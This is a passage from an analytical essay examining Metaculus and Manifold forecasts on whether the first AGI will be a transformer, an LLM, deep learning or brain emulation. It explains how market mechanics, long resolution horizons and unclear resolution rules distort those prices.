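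Naming a reference model is simpler. Alexander uses Claude Opus 4.7 as the example in the family tree. A question writer could ask for the latest landmark that the first AGI shares with it. An open-weight model such as Kimi K3 would be a better reference because anyone can inspect its layers.

However, the family tree is a flawed model because ideas in AI recombine in a way that species don't. A reasoning model built entirely from Mamba layers would share the 2024 landmark with today's LLMs but not the 2017 one, so judging by the latest shared landmark would make it look closer to them than it is. Comparing the two systems feature by feature would be better.

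Graded answers avoid forcing a mixed result into YES or NO. The forum post *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers my current ai progress models* separates four cases. LLMs may already be generally intelligent and improving continuously; they may become AGI after a jump; they may never become AGI but still automate the research that improves them; or they may neither become AGI nor automate that research. The third case is useful because LLMs could then help invent a successor, an outcome that a YES-or-NO question about "current methods" does not classify well.

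A market could also make partial payouts. Suppose it gives equal weight to five features: text pretraining, a transformer, reinforcement learning, fixed weights after deployment, and an LLM that makes the decisions. The system in the table has four of them, so each YES share would pay M0.80.

Very different beliefs can produce the same price. One trader might be sure that the first AGI will have exactly four of the five features, and another might give an 80% chance to all five and a 20% chance to none. Both would value a share at M0.80. Five separate markets with the same AGI trigger would show which features traders expect the first AGI to have, but not which combinations they expect.

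## What have the forecasts been, and how have they moved?

Metaculus users have put deep learning at about 95% and brain emulation at 3% or less. Manifold traders have been much less sure about transformers and LLMs, and some of their prices have swung by 20 points or more.

The dated forecasts start in autumn 2024. By then, Metaculus users had been answering the emulation question for almost eight years and the deep-learning question for four, so the figures can't show whether earlier events such as the release of ChatGPT changed anyone's mind. The LessWrong questions from 2020 have no published combined forecast, only the answers that individual readers recorded by clicking a bar under each question. The latest figures are from mid-2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

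Three questions in the table are closely related to those in earlier sections. Manifold's *What will be true about the first AGI that becomes accessible to everyone?* lets traders bet separately on twenty statements, including that this AGI will be "Transformer based or mix of Transformer and other architectures". In Manifold's *Will the first artificial superintelligence (ASI) be a large language model (LLM)?*, the creator will use their own judgment to decide what counts as a superintelligence, and a poll will decide whether it is an LLM. The third question, on Metaculus, is whether mind uploading will happen before AGI.

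Where the exact opening date is unknown, the table gives a date by which the question was open. The figures in brackets are the number of forecasters or traders.

| Question | Platform | Opened | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AGI based on deep learning | Metaculus | 7 June 2020 | Oct 2024: 95% (267); Nov 2025: 95% (274) |
| Brain emulation as the first route | Metaculus | 6 Nov 2016 | Autumn 2024: 2% (count unknown); before Oct 2025: 1.5% (429); early Oct 2025: 1.3% (434); late Oct 2025: 1% (434) |
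| Hanson wins his bet with Barnett on ems | Metaculus | By autumn 2024 | Autumn 2024: 3% (71) |
| Mind uploading before AGI | Metaculus | By mid-2026 | Mid-2026: 0.5% (92) |
| First AGI a transformer | Manifold | By Feb 2026 | 1 Feb 2026: 51%; 23 Feb 2026: 44% (counts unknown) |
| First robotic AGI transformer-like | Manifold | By Oct 2025 | Oct 2025: 31% (8); Feb 2026: 31% (8) |
| First accessible AGI a transformer or a mixture | Manifold | By Nov 2024 | Nov 2024: 75% (28 across all twenty statements) |
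| LLMs capable of AGI (King) | Manifold | By early 2024 | Sept 2024: 61% (72); Dec 2024: 48% (88); Feb 2025: 60% (91); Apr 2025: 75% (96); June 2025: 74% (98) |
| First superintelligence an LLM | Manifold | By July 2025 | July 2025: 41% (7) |
| AGI from tweaking current LLMs (RedderThanEver) | Manifold | By spring 2024 | Apr 2025: 18% (26); May 2026: 19% (27) |
| Transformers as the last technology (ChinmayTheMathGuy) | Manifold | By May 2026 | May 2026 (9): transformers alone 7%; breakthroughs built on transformers 50%; another large foundation model 5%; paradigm shift 38% |

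### Why the Metaculus forecasts barely moved

Barnett's deep-learning question gained only seven forecasters between October 2024 and November 2025. Metaculus's question about the date of the first general AI system gained about 400 between February 2025 and mid-2026, and its median moved by more than three years and then most of the way back. The steady 95% on Barnett's question may reflect a settled opinion, or it may mean that few people returned to the question.

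The median would have been hard to move in any case. Metaculus gives newer forecasts more weight, so seven newcomers among 274 forecasters would carry about a fifth of the total weight if nobody else updated. If all seven had answered 50%, the new median would have been roughly the 37th percentile of the older forecasts. That forecast could easily have been 90% or more, so the median might have fallen by only a few points.

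The mean responds more than the median to individual changes. On Barnett's question, the mean rose from 84.8% in October 2024 to 85.1% a month later, with the same median and the same 267 forecasters. If the mean counts everyone equally, one person moving from 15% to 95% would account for the whole change.

The forecast on Metaculus' 2016 emulation question, *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route…*, appears to have halved in a year, from 2% to 1%, but much of this could be rounding. Those figures come from two lists of related questions, one beside Anthony's question about how much computing power it takes to match a human mind and the other beside Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019). The question's own page gave 1.3% in early October 2025. It gave 1.5% when there were five fewer forecasters, with the middle half of the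 answers between 1% and 3%. If the lists round to whole percentages, they would show 1.5% as 2% and 1.3% as 1%, so the real change may have been only 0.2 points. New forecasters didn't cause the last step, because the count stayed at 434.

Metaculus users' other forecasts help explain why they give emulation so little chance. In late October 2025, the median forecast for the first full emulation of a human brain was November 2073, from 173 forecasters, while the median for the first general AI system was June 2033. For emulation to produce the first general AI system, it would have to come decades earlier than forecast, or other kinds of AI decades later, or some of each. The median emulation date also falls after the 2016 question's 2060 deadline.

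In mid-2026, Metaculus users gave mind uploading a 0.5% chance of happening before AGI and a 4.5% chance of happening by five years after AGI. If the same users had made both forecasts, they would be assigning 4 of the 4.5 percentage points to the five years after AGI. Perhaps these users expect AGI to do much of the research that uploading requires.

The forecast on Barnett's question about the bet with Hanson was 3%, close to the 2% on the emulation question in the same season. The one-point gap is too small to interpret because the questions had different terms and different crowds.

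### King's market and the pretraining plateau

The clearest link between news and a forecast is in King's market on whether LLMs are capable of reaching AGI. It stood at 61% on Manifold in September 2024. On 11 November, Reuters reported that Ilya Sutskever thought the results of scaling up pretraining, the initial training on text, had plateaued. A trader posted the report in the comments. Someone also quoted Emmett Shear, OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, who thought it increasingly obvious that making transformers bigger wouldn't lead to human-level general intelligence.

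Comments on Manifold show that the price was unstable that month. One trader bought NO at 37%. Another bet M500 on YES and moved the price from 40% to 65%, and a bet of M250 moved it from 54% to 63%. By December, the market was at 48%.

The reports explain the timing better than they justify the fall. A trader pointed out that Sutskever had said that pretraining, not LLMs, had plateaued. Developers had just found another way to improve LLMs, using reinforcement learning to make them better at reasoning. King's market is also about whether any LLM design could be an AGI, including designs that nobody has tried yet. Slower gains from one stage of training are much stronger evidence on RedderThanEver's question, which is about tweaks to the current framework. No price for that market is available from those months.

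The swings also reflect how little money it took to move the price. Under the simplest version of Manifold's pricing rule, a pool that would hold *S* shares of each kind at 50% holds *S*√(*p*/(1 − *p*)) NO shares when the price is *p*. A bet on YES adds its own size to the pool's NO shares. For the M500 bet, ignoring fees and other users' standing offers,

500 = *S*(√(0.65/0.35) − √(0.40/0.60)) ≈ 0.546*S*

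so *S* is about 915. A newcomer could have moved this market by 25 points with half of their M1,000 starting balance.

Still, more than one person contributed to the fall between September and December. Total trading roughly doubled, from M7,351 to about M15,000, and sixteen people joined. With a pool of the same size, about M220 on NO would have moved the price from 61% to 48%. Traders bet more than thirty times that amount, so most of their bets cancelled out. They seem to have disagreed about what the news meant, although some may just have been buying and then selling for a quick profit.

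The price was back at 60% in February 2025 and reached 75% in April. A trader on Manifold who was buying YES pointed to Claude's progress at coding, citing major improvements from the original Claude Sonnet 3.5 to its updated version and again to Sonnet 3.7, with about four months between releases. The trader also argued that today's LLMs were very unlikely to fail King's requirement that an AGI be usefully fast, because they take a fixed amount of time to produce each token.

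This is a plausible cause of the rise, but it may have acted through just one trader. Only five traders joined between February and April, and by the same formula, moving the price from 60% to 75% would take less than M500. The trader also wrote that they were betting to signal what they knew about the eventual resolution, regardless of what the bets might pay.

By June the price was 74%. Another trader on Manifold thought that something close to a standard transformer would probably not be enough, and that AGI might need one deep insight, leading to a "transformerish" but meaningfully different design. But they decided that the answer was obviously YES on one reading of the rules, called the question ill-defined and left without trading, so the price doesn't reflect their view.

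### Prices with few trades behind them

The price of Manifold's market on tweaking current LLMs also barely moved, rising one point between April 2025 and May 2026. Traders bet only M66 in those thirteen months, taking total trading from M931 to M997. GPT-5 came out during that time, but with so little trading, the price is almost no evidence of whether the release changed people's views.

Manifold's robotic-AGI market stood at 31% in October 2025, with eight traders and M140 of trading. All three numbers were the same in February 2026, so apparently nobody had traded in between.

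The transformer market fell from 51% on 1 February 2026 to 44% on 23 February, for no visible reason. Its only visible trade, a purchase of M100 of YES, should have raised the price, and was already listed on Manifold on 1 February, before the fall. A bet of about M135 on NO would have caused the drop if the pool were as deep as the one in King's market, while M15 would have been enough if the pool held 100 shares of each kind at even odds. The actual size of the pool and the number of traders are unknown.

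The 44% on Manifold also predates Kimi K3, the hybrid that Moonshot AI released that July. K3 made it more plausible that the first AGI will be a hybrid, but traders could reasonably have responded by buying either YES or NO, depending on whether they expected Robincvgr to count K3's other layers as attention.

Some prices in Manifold's market on the first accessible AGI may not be forecasts. In November 2024, six of the twenty statements stood at exactly 50%, including that the AGI's weights will change while it runs and that it will have an infinite context window. This is most likely because nobody had traded on them since they were added, so the prices don't show that traders gave even odds to continual learning. The 75% for a transformer or a mixture is more informative because someone must have moved it, though the market's 28 traders were spread across all the statements.

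### Do the forecasts fit together?

The forecasts are 19% for a tweaked version of current LLMs, 44% for a transformer and 95% for deep learning, which is consistent because each category includes the one before it.

Comparing the 19% with the 44% is a weak test of consistency, however. A language model made mostly of Mamba layers could count as a tweaked LLM under RedderThanEver's rules without being a transformer under Robincvgr's. If traders expected the first AGI to be such a model, the 19% could have been higher than the 44% without contradiction. A stricter test is that neither figure should exceed the one for deep learning, and both are far below it.

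The 46% chance of a transformer given deep learning (44% divided by 95%) would be a sound estimate if the same people had made both forecasts at the same time about the same event. They didn't, and fairly small changes in the assumptions alter the result:

- **Date.** The transformer price from three weeks earlier, 51%, gives 54%.
- **Crowd.** Manifold's traders may be less confident in deep learning than Metaculus users are. If they gave it 80%, their chance of a transformer given deep learning would be 55%.
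- **Deadline.** The transformer market excludes a first AGI that arrives after its cut-off, while the deep-learning question stays open until the end of 2099. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the first AGI arrives after the cut-off, and only a 10% chance that such a late AGI is a transformer. The overall chance of a transformer is then 0.8 × 44% + 0.2 × 10%, or about 37%, and dividing by 95% gives 39%.

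A different kind of AGI trigger could change the answer more than any of these. The 46% is best treated as a rough illustration, since it may not match the opinion of any forecaster on either site.

In November 2024, traders in one market gave 75% to a transformer or a hybrid of a transformer and something else. That market uses the long Turing test from *AGI When?*, which is probably also the trigger for Robincvgr's market, although it requires public access to the system. If the same traders had set both prices on the same day, the 31-point difference between 75% and 44% would mostly be the probability of a hybrid in which attention does half of the mixing or less. That is plausible, given how many developers now build such models. But the two prices are fifteen months apart, and different people may have set them.

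In ChinmayTheMathGuy's market, the first two answers, transformers alone and breakthroughs that build on transformers, add up to 57%, which falls between the other two figures. A hybrid could count there if people still thought of the transformer as the key part. That test is looser than Robincvgr's majority rule but stricter than allowing any mixture. The three prices rise as the rules count more hybrids, as they should, though with so few traders this could be luck.

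The prices for LLMs differ even more, from 19% for tweaking current ones to 74% for King's question. A trader can believe both, because they might think that some future LLM design could be an AGI, but that it would differ too much from the current framework to count as a tweak, or that developers will reach AGI first with something else. The 41% for the first superintelligence being an LLM is also compatible with King's 74%. If the first superintelligence is an LLM, an LLM can presumably reach AGI too, unless it needs more computing power than King's rules allow. But an LLM could reach AGI without the first superintelligence being an LLM. One commenter on Manifold argued that people will build an AGI and the AGI will build the superintelligence, in which case nobody can say much about the superintelligence's architecture.

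### Why 38% for a paradigm shift is compatible with 95% for deep learning

In May 2026, nine traders on Manifold gave a 38% chance to the answer that AGI needs "a paradigm shift", with JEPA as the example. If a paradigm shift meant abandoning deep learning, the traders would be giving at most a 62% chance that AGI will use deep learning, and they would disagree sharply with Metaculus users.

JEPA is a form of deep learning, though. It changes what the network learns to predict, but the network still has many layers and learns by gradient descent. Someone who accepts both the 95% and the 38% has only 5 percentage points for everything outside deep learning, so at least 33 of the 38 points for "paradigm shift" must go to new kinds of deep learning. If they use the Metaculus mean of about 85% instead of the median, that minimum falls to about 23 points.

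Those points could cover many designs. Sutton and Javed's agent that learns from its own experience might be one, if its continual learning takes place in a deep network. Some could be transformers, as Meta's JEPA models for images and video are. The same machine could then resolve both Barnett's question and Robincvgr's market YES, and still count as a paradigm shift in ChinmayTheMathGuy's market.

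Combining this market with RedderThanEver's, both at May 2026 prices, gives a rough idea of how large a change traders expect. If "transformers alone" counts as a tweak to current LLMs, it accounts for 7 points of RedderThanEver's 19%. If the other 12 points come from the 50% for breakthroughs built on transformers, the remaining 38 points of that 50% are for breakthroughs too big for RedderThanEver to count as tweaks to current LLMs. But only M127 had been traded in the four-way market, so one more modest bet could have changed this split considerably.

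## How do distant or doubtful resolutions distort the forecasts?

One trader complained that King's market on whether LLMs are capable of AGI "effectively cannot resolve to no". King will settle it only when there is broad agreement on the answer. If the first AGI is an LLM, people could agree on YES almost at once. But an AGI of another kind wouldn't prove that an LLM couldn't have reached AGI too, so a NO resolution may have to wait for a much better theory of intelligence. King warns in a note on Manifold that this gives traders who prefer mana now to mana later a reason to bet on YES.

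### When YES could pay decades before NO

Suppose a trader gives YES a 60% chance, expects a YES to pay in 10 years and a NO in 75, and discounts future mana by 5% a year. The two shares are then worth:

YES: 0.60/1.05¹⁰ ≈ M0.37

NO: 0.40/1.05⁷⁵ ≈ M0.01

This trader would buy YES only at a price below 37%, and NO only if the price of YES were above 99%. At any price in between, the trader would do better to keep the mana. If the mana had no other use, though, the trader would compare the two shares and prefer YES at any price up to 97% (0.37/0.38). So the long wait discourages trading, and the unequal waits push the people who do trade towards YES.

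The transformer market will take a long time to resolve, but it lacks this asymmetry because the arrival of the first AGI will resolve it to either YES or NO. Someone who assigns a 60% probability to a transformer and is sure that AGI will arrive in ten years would buy YES only below 37% and NO only above 75%.

Waiting also tends to push prices towards 50%, because the cheaper share ties up less money. In an example from *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026), a two-cent error in a price near 20% offers an 11.1% return to someone buying YES but only 2.5% to someone buying NO. Traders therefore correct prices that are too low sooner than prices that are too high. Above 50%, the reverse is true. By this argument, the 19% on tweaking current LLMs may be slightly too high. This effect pulls King's 74% down, while the unequal waits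 push it up.

Estimates of the pull towards 50% differ widely. Page and Clemen (2013) studied more than 500,000 transactions on the exchange Intrade and found biases of roughly 5 to 11 percentage points. Maresca used LLMs as simulated traders and found a bias of only 0.72 points when the wait grew from four days to two years. The simulated traders had the same information in both cases, whereas in real markets distant events are also harder to predict. But LLMs may trade more rationally than people, and two years is short compared with the wait on any of these questions.

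*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* estimates the discount for waiting from real contracts whose outcome was nearly certain. Adjusting for it removed 48% to 88% of the relationship between those contracts' prices and their time to settlement, so much of what looks like bad forecasting reflects this discount.

King's market has traded between 37% and 75%, so its traders clearly don't all follow the arithmetic above. One reason, besides the market's small size, is that they can sell before it resolves. Someone who bought YES at 60% in February 2025 could have sold at 75% in April, for a gain of 25% in two months. Someone who bought NO when YES stood at 61% in September 2024 could have gained a third by December. A trader who plans to sell early is forecasting the price a few months ahead, and may not care when the market resolves.

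According to *Problems with Manifold's Loan System*, Manifold lends traders back 1% of their remaining stake each day without interest, and they repay the total when the market resolves. The essay argues that this only slightly reduces the value lost while waiting. For someone who discounts by 1% a day, a fair M100 bet that settles in a week loses 6.8 mana in value without loans and 6.6 with them.

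Over decades, the loans make a much bigger difference, because traders get 97% of their stake back within a year. If the trader in the King example could borrow on these terms without limit, buying YES would be worthwhile at any price up to 94%, because a winning bet would pay in 10 years and a losing one wouldn't have to be repaid for 75. At a price of 74%, even someone who gave YES a 16% chance would expect to break even. The loans remove most of the cost of waiting but leave the difference in timing, which then has more influence on the price.

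Manifold's *New financial system* (2026) limits most users' total loans to their net worth, and their loans on any one market to 5% of it. One trader pointed out that a cap on total loans pushes people back towards short-term markets, where the same borrowed mana earns a profit sooner.

### When winnings are worth less after AGI

King's note also describes a bias in the other direction. A trader who expects AGI to kill everyone has little use for mana that arrives just after AGI. Suppose this trader gives YES a 60% chance, and expects a 50% chance of being alive to enjoy the winnings if the answer is YES and 90% if it is NO. To this trader, a YES share is worth 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 and a NO share is worth 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36, so the trader should bet like someone who gives YES only about a 45% chance.

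A very good outcome can have the same effect. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) notes that a bet on unimaginable wealth pays out when the reward matters least.

The transformer market avoids most of this problem because both answers pay only after AGI arrives. Fear of catastrophe changes the price only if traders think transformers are more or less dangerous than the alternatives. For example, a trader might think AGI has a 44% chance of being a transformer, and expect a 50% chance of surviving a transformer AGI and a 70% chance of surviving any other AGI. That trader should bet as if the chance of a transformer were 36%.

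### What a forecast means if AGI comes late or never

The questions have three different rules for an AGI that doesn't arrive in time. To compare them, suppose a forecaster has these beliefs about when the first AGI will arrive and whether it will be a transformer:

- Before 2049: 70% likely, and 60% likely to be a transformer.
- From 2049 to 2059: 10% likely, and 30% likely to be a transformer.
- From 2060 to 2099: 10% likely, and 10% likely to be a transformer.
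- Not before 2100: 10% likely.

If each rule applied to the question "Will the first AGI be a transformer?", this forecaster should give three different answers.

| If no AGI arrives | Where the rule comes from | What the forecast assumes | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| N/A in 2049 | Robincvgr's transformer market | AGI arrives before 2049 | 60% |
| Ambiguous in 2060 | The 2016 emulation question, since its 2018 edit | AGI arrives before 2060 | 56% |
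| NO in 2100 | Barnett's robotic-AGI market | Nothing | 46% |

An early cancellation date favours methods that already work over methods like emulation that may need more time. The third rule lowers the forecast for every method. If each possible method had its own market under that rule, this forecaster's answers would add up to only 90%.

Cancelling a question because its wording is unclear has a similar effect. The invented trader from the discussion of hybrids gives 25% to full attention, 55% to a hybrid like K3 and 20% to something else. If the market would resolve N/A for a hybrid, the trader should ignore that case and answer 25/45, or 56%.

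### Who decides the hard cases

The rules of King's market don't bar Manifold users who own shares in it from voting on disputes. The question of whether Metaculus's general AI question is too weak is listed as closing in the year 3000, and its creator will resolve it based on whether they "feel comfortable" calling the system AGI. Robincvgr may have to rely on a developer's marketing to resolve a question.

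Traders have to forecast these decisions as well as the technology, so someone who was certain that the first AGI would be a hybrid like K3 could still forecast only 50%.

Discretion can also change when a market pays out. RedderThanEver's market on tweaking current LLMs can resolve YES only once an AGI exists, but it can resolve NO earlier if AI researchers reach a consensus against the idea. Its end date on Manifold will be "extended as needed". Impatient traders therefore have a reason to prefer NO in this market and YES in King's, which may explain a little of the gap between 19% and 74%.

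Metaculus leaves less to individuals. Its guidelines, *Question writing*, tell authors not to give themselves or other users the power to resolve a question, so the panel in Anthony's 2020 question on weakly general AI wouldn't be allowed now. They also reject questions that would take administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they are important enough. Deciding whether an undisclosed hybrid is a transformer would probably take longer.

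Metaculus also warns in its general FAQ against questions with no clear way to resolve NO. If YES and annulment are the only realistic outcomes, forecasters have no reason to give a low probability. King's market has much the same problem.

### What Metaculus rewards on a question that closes in 2099

Barnett's deep-learning question runs for about 79 and a half years. Metaculus averages each forecaster's score over that whole period and counts every day after an early resolution as zero. If AGI arrived in November 2030 and the answer was YES, someone who had answered 95% since the first day would have scored +93 for 13% of the period, which averages to about +12. Someone who joined in December 2026 would score less than +5, and answering 99% instead of 95% would add only 0.3 points, so forecasters get very little reward for studying the question carefully.

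Because of the zeros, users do best by forecasting what they believe at any moment, even if one answer is likely to come sooner. Metaculus gives the example of a question on whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve early only if the answer is YES. Without the zeros, users could score better by answering nearly 100% at first and lowering their forecasts as the deadline approached.

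Scoring rewards honest forecasts only if users care equally about points in 2030 and 2090. Suppose a user sees an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2060, and a 98% chance that it will be based on deep learning if it does, but only 80% if it comes later. The honest forecast for deep learning is about 94%, but a user who doesn't expect to be around for a late resolution might as well answer 98%.

The low stakes may also help a minority of low forecasts persist on Barnett's question, where the median was 95%, since users lose little by leaving an unusual answer in place for years. The mean was 84.8% in October 2024, so the lower half of the forecasters averaged at most 75%, if the median and the mean weight people in the same way.

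### How accurate are forecasts over such long periods?

There is little evidence on long-range forecasts. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* analysed 47,548 predictions from PredictionBook, a site where anyone could record a forecast, but only 1,369 of them were made more than five years ahead. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

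Predictions for more than five years ahead scored better (0.140) than those for less than a year ahead (0.162). People seem to have asked easier questions about the distant future, on which forecasters could safely give more extreme probabilities, so distance itself probably didn't make forecasting easier.

They also overestimated the chance of YES, and the error grew with the length of the period. A simple correction fitted to the data lowers a 95% forecast to about 88% for periods under a year and about 71% for periods over five years. This correction does not suit Barnett's question about deep learning. Most PredictionBook questions were about whether something would happen and resolved NO if it didn't, whereas if AGI arrives, some method must have produced it. The correction is more relevant to the robotic-AGI market, which resolves NO if nothing happens.

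The same data give little reason to trust small crowds of beginners. Users who had made only one prediction scored 0.245, barely better than always answering 50%, while those with more than 100 scored 0.153. Manifold reports that its prices are within 4 percentage points of the true probability on average, but that average covers the whole site and is not specific to markets with seven or eight traders. The site is also too young to have settled any market that ran for decades.

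*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* reviews the older evidence. The psychologist Philip Tetlock wrote in 2015 that there was no evidence anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious. But in a 2023 study, experts forecasting slow-changing features of world politics 25 years ahead had a Brier score of 0.07. This is good, but low scores are easy to get when events are rare. If an event happens 7% of the time, someone who always answers 7% also scores about 0.07.

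A good short-term record may not help much with these questions. The essay notes that people who predict no change do well until something changes. If there is a 2% chance of a pandemic each year, forecasters who answer 0% will usually have a better record for decades than those who answer 2%. Likewise, anyone who has predicted every year since 2020 that transformers would still lead the following year has done very well, but that record is weak evidence about when transformers will stop leading.

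Forecasters can do well over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. But those forecasters were extending measured trends, and the architecture of the first AGI has no comparable trend to extend.

### Could better rules fix this?

Paying interest on open bets is the most direct way to compensate traders for waiting. In Maresca's simulation, interest removed about 83% of the accuracy loss caused by the longer wait and raised the share of wealth traders invested from 17% to 62%.

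In King's market, the effect of interest would depend on how Manifold paid it. If Manifold paid 5% a year in extra shares, the growth would exactly offset the trader's 5% discount, so the trader who gives YES a 60% chance would value a YES share at M0.60 and a NO share at M0.40, whenever the market resolved. If Manifold paid the 5% in mana on the current price, the same trader would buy YES at any price up to 97%, because even a losing bet would earn interest for 75 years.

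Manifold introduced 5% interest and withdrew it in January 2026, partly because users were creating fake markets to collect it. The site considered paying interest in shares workable but too confusing for users. Interest may also be too low to attract the best traders. Manifold's *Margin loans are good, and complement interest payments* (2026) points out that these traders expect to earn more by betting elsewhere. *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* (2024) estimates that a ten-year bet on Interactive Brokers, which pays interest on real-money contracts, still needs an edge of about 20% to match ordinary investments. Interest also doesn't address the distortions caused by the prospect of catastrophe or by unclear rules.

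When a question's rules are unclear, a panel can decide how it resolves. Many of the questions in *AI safety forecasting questions* (Mathers, Leech and colleagues, 2023), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, resolve to the best estimate of a "resolution council", a panel that makes a judgement where no published source can settle the matter. Such a panel could decide whether a hybrid's linear layers count as attention, and its members would hold no shares in the result if the rules barred them from trading.

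The list's own question about method is whether the first AI that can do or learn any intellectual task as well as a normal college-educated American adult will be "trained using gradient descent". This wording is more precise than "based on deep learning". The question doesn't mention the council, but a panel would still be useful if, for example, an LLM trained by gradient descent wrote an AGI made of explicit rules.

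Metaculus already uses councils for questions that it thinks could be among the most important 1% on the site. It can replace members who become unavailable, which is essential for a question that may stay open until 2099, but a council can't judge an architecture that the developer keeps secret.

A council that had to answer on a fixed date could also remove the asymmetry in King's market. If the question were "In 2040, will the council think that an LLM could be an AGI?", YES and NO would pay on the same day. But traders would be forecasting the opinion of a panel that might still have no AGI to examine, and those who expected a deadly AGI before 2040 would still discount their winnings.

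*Hurdles of using forecasting*, the companion to the question list, describes an even quicker option, asking what another group will forecast in a year. Traders would hardly need to discount the payment, and there would be little risk of a catastrophe before they were paid. But the median on Barnett's question has stayed at 95%, so someone who gave deep learning only a 60% chance should still predict a median of about 95% next year. Traders would therefore be rewarded for knowing what Metaculus users think rather than for knowing about AI.

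The essay also discusses combining the answers to several overlapping questions into an index. This would make a forecast less dependent on one definition of a transformer, but it wouldn't average out a bias that all the questions share, such as one caused by an early cancellation date.

Its three proposals for the future are more general. One is to give more weight to people who did well on short-term questions, which it calls a "Faustian bargain" because the skill may not carry over. On questions about architecture, this could reward people who habitually predict no change, but it would at least reduce the influence of beginners and of people who aren't trying. Another is to invest in better forecasting methods designed for particular decisions, which might be worthwhile but isn't yet specific enough to test against these problems.

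The remaining proposal is to write down explicit hypotheses and update their probabilities as evidence arrives. Forecasters could then learn something before AGI arrives, because each new hybrid or non-neural system would count for or against a hypothesis. But the right hypothesis may be missing from the list, which, according to the essay, is probably common in AI. When Metaculus users began forecasting brain emulation in November 2016, nobody could have listed the transformer as a rival, because researchers didn't publish it until the following year.

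## Do shorter-dated bets and surveys of researchers agree with the platforms?

The AI researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush have a bet on whether a "Transformer-like model" will still hold the state of the art in most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet that it will. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* lets traders bet on the same proposition. Traders don't have to wait for AGI or worry that they will die before they can collect, so the price should avoid most of the distortions that affect the long-dated questions.

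The definition of a transformer is still a problem. The market doesn't define "Transformer-like", and one trader complained that the wager's website gave no details either. Another trader asked Rush about mixture-of-experts models and reported that Rush said they count as long as the experts are transformers. Taken literally, Rush's answer would exclude Kimi K3, as Robincvgr's similar rule would, but Rush presumably didn't mean it that way.

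Someone also asked about Jamba, a hybrid of Mamba and transformer layers. One trader betting on YES assumed that a transformer combined with other components would qualify if those components weren't "breakthrough technologies on their own", and gave document retrieval as an example. Mamba layers are a much bigger addition than document retrieval, so it's unclear whether hybrids meet this standard.

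The price on Manifold was 56% in August 2025, with 126 traders, and 64% in April 2026, the latest available, with 129. One trader had sold their NO shares because they expected researchers to mostly stop searching for new architectures and work on training methods such as GRPO instead. This is a sensible reason to expect transformers to last, although the release of K3 that July showed that some labs were still changing the layers.

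By early December 2026, a completely new design has almost no time left to lead on most language benchmarks. YES could still lose if the best model is a hybrid and Frankle and Rush decide that it isn't transformer-like. If the best model is closed, they may not know its layer counts. But most people would probably call a model with full attention in a quarter of its layers "like" a transformer, so 64% for YES now looks low.

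Metaculus users have been more confident on *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art…* (2024), which also covers most language benchmarks and has the same target date. The median was 72% from 13 forecasters in October 2024, and 90% from 16 in 2025. Under Metaculus's weighting, the three newest of 16 forecasts carry about 41% of the weight, and more if some older ones have lapsed, so three newcomers could have caused most of this rise.

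Judging by the titles, the Metaculus question is also stricter, because every transformer is "transformer-like" but not every transformer-like model is a transformer. Its probability should therefore be no higher than Manifold's, yet it was 90% in the same year Manifold's was 56%. The two crowds must have disagreed about the technology or about how someone would apply the rules.

If Frankle wins, no architecture clearly unlike the transformer will have displaced it in language tasks in the nine and a half years since its invention. That result would matter most to people who expect AGI within a year or two. Forecasters could learn more from a win for Rush, but only if a model with little or no attention took the lead. If Rush won because a leading hybrid didn't qualify as a transformer, they would mainly have learned how to classify hybrids.

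### Will transformers still lead at the end of 2027?

In Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?*, hybrids that contain transformer components don't count as a loss of dominance. The market resolves YES if, by the end of 2027, transformers no longer dominate most of four fields: language, computer vision, multimodal learning (which combines, for example, text and images) and time-series forecasting. The criteria are benchmark results, use in products and research, and adoption by major labs. The market stood at 15% in April 2026, with six traders.

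Transformers need three of the four areas for a majority, so they would lose if other designs took over computer vision and time-series forecasting, even if every leading language model remained a transformer. That would be weak evidence about the first AGI. If labs switched entirely to hybrids with one full-attention layer in twelve, transformers would keep their dominance under these rules, but Robincvgr might decide that none of the leading models was a transformer. A trader can therefore accept both this market's 15% and the 44% for the first AGI being a transformer.

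A Manifold market by Matthew Barnett allows a better comparison between the near and distant future. *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* resolves YES if the model Barnett personally considers best uses a transformer-like architecture. Its definition of such an architecture starts from the same list of parts as the one in his robotic-AGI market. In October 2025, the 2027 market stood at 63%, with ten traders, and the robotic-AGI market stood at 31%.

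The definition of a transformer therefore can't explain much of this 32-point gap. Part of the gap exists because the robotic market resolves NO if no robotic AGI appears by 2100. If traders gave a 70% chance that one would appear, the 31% would imply a 44% chance that such an AGI would be transformer-like (0.31/0.7). The other 19 points would then reflect the later date, the need to control a robot, and the individual views of very few traders.

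### Did deep learning hit a wall by 2025?

Manifold's *By EOY 2026, will it seem as if deep learning hit a wall…* (EOY means "end of year") covers progress up to the end of 2025. "Hit a wall" means that AI's underlying capabilities have advanced much more slowly than they did from 2021 to 2023, regardless of economic effects. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz will soon have to judge the question by the consensus of opinion, using a poll if necessary. In September 2024, the price was 23%, with 164 traders.

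Some of those traders noticed that AI could "hit a wall" under this definition while still improving, if it improved much more slowly. One objected that this would only be diminishing returns, but accepted that the market would resolve according to the definition. Another asked how much more work and money each new model would have to require before the market resolved YES.

The other wall market has a more serious flaw, because its written rule is the opposite of what its title implies. In Manifold's *In 2026, will it be apparent deep learning hit a non-transient wall*, the creator will compare the best model of 2026 with the best of 2025, then resolve NO if there was no significant progress and YES otherwise. The market stood at 21% in December 2025, with nine traders. They were probably following the title, since under the written rule that price would mean a 79% chance that AI made no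 significant progress in 2026. The rules also exclude N/A, so the creator has to choose YES or NO.

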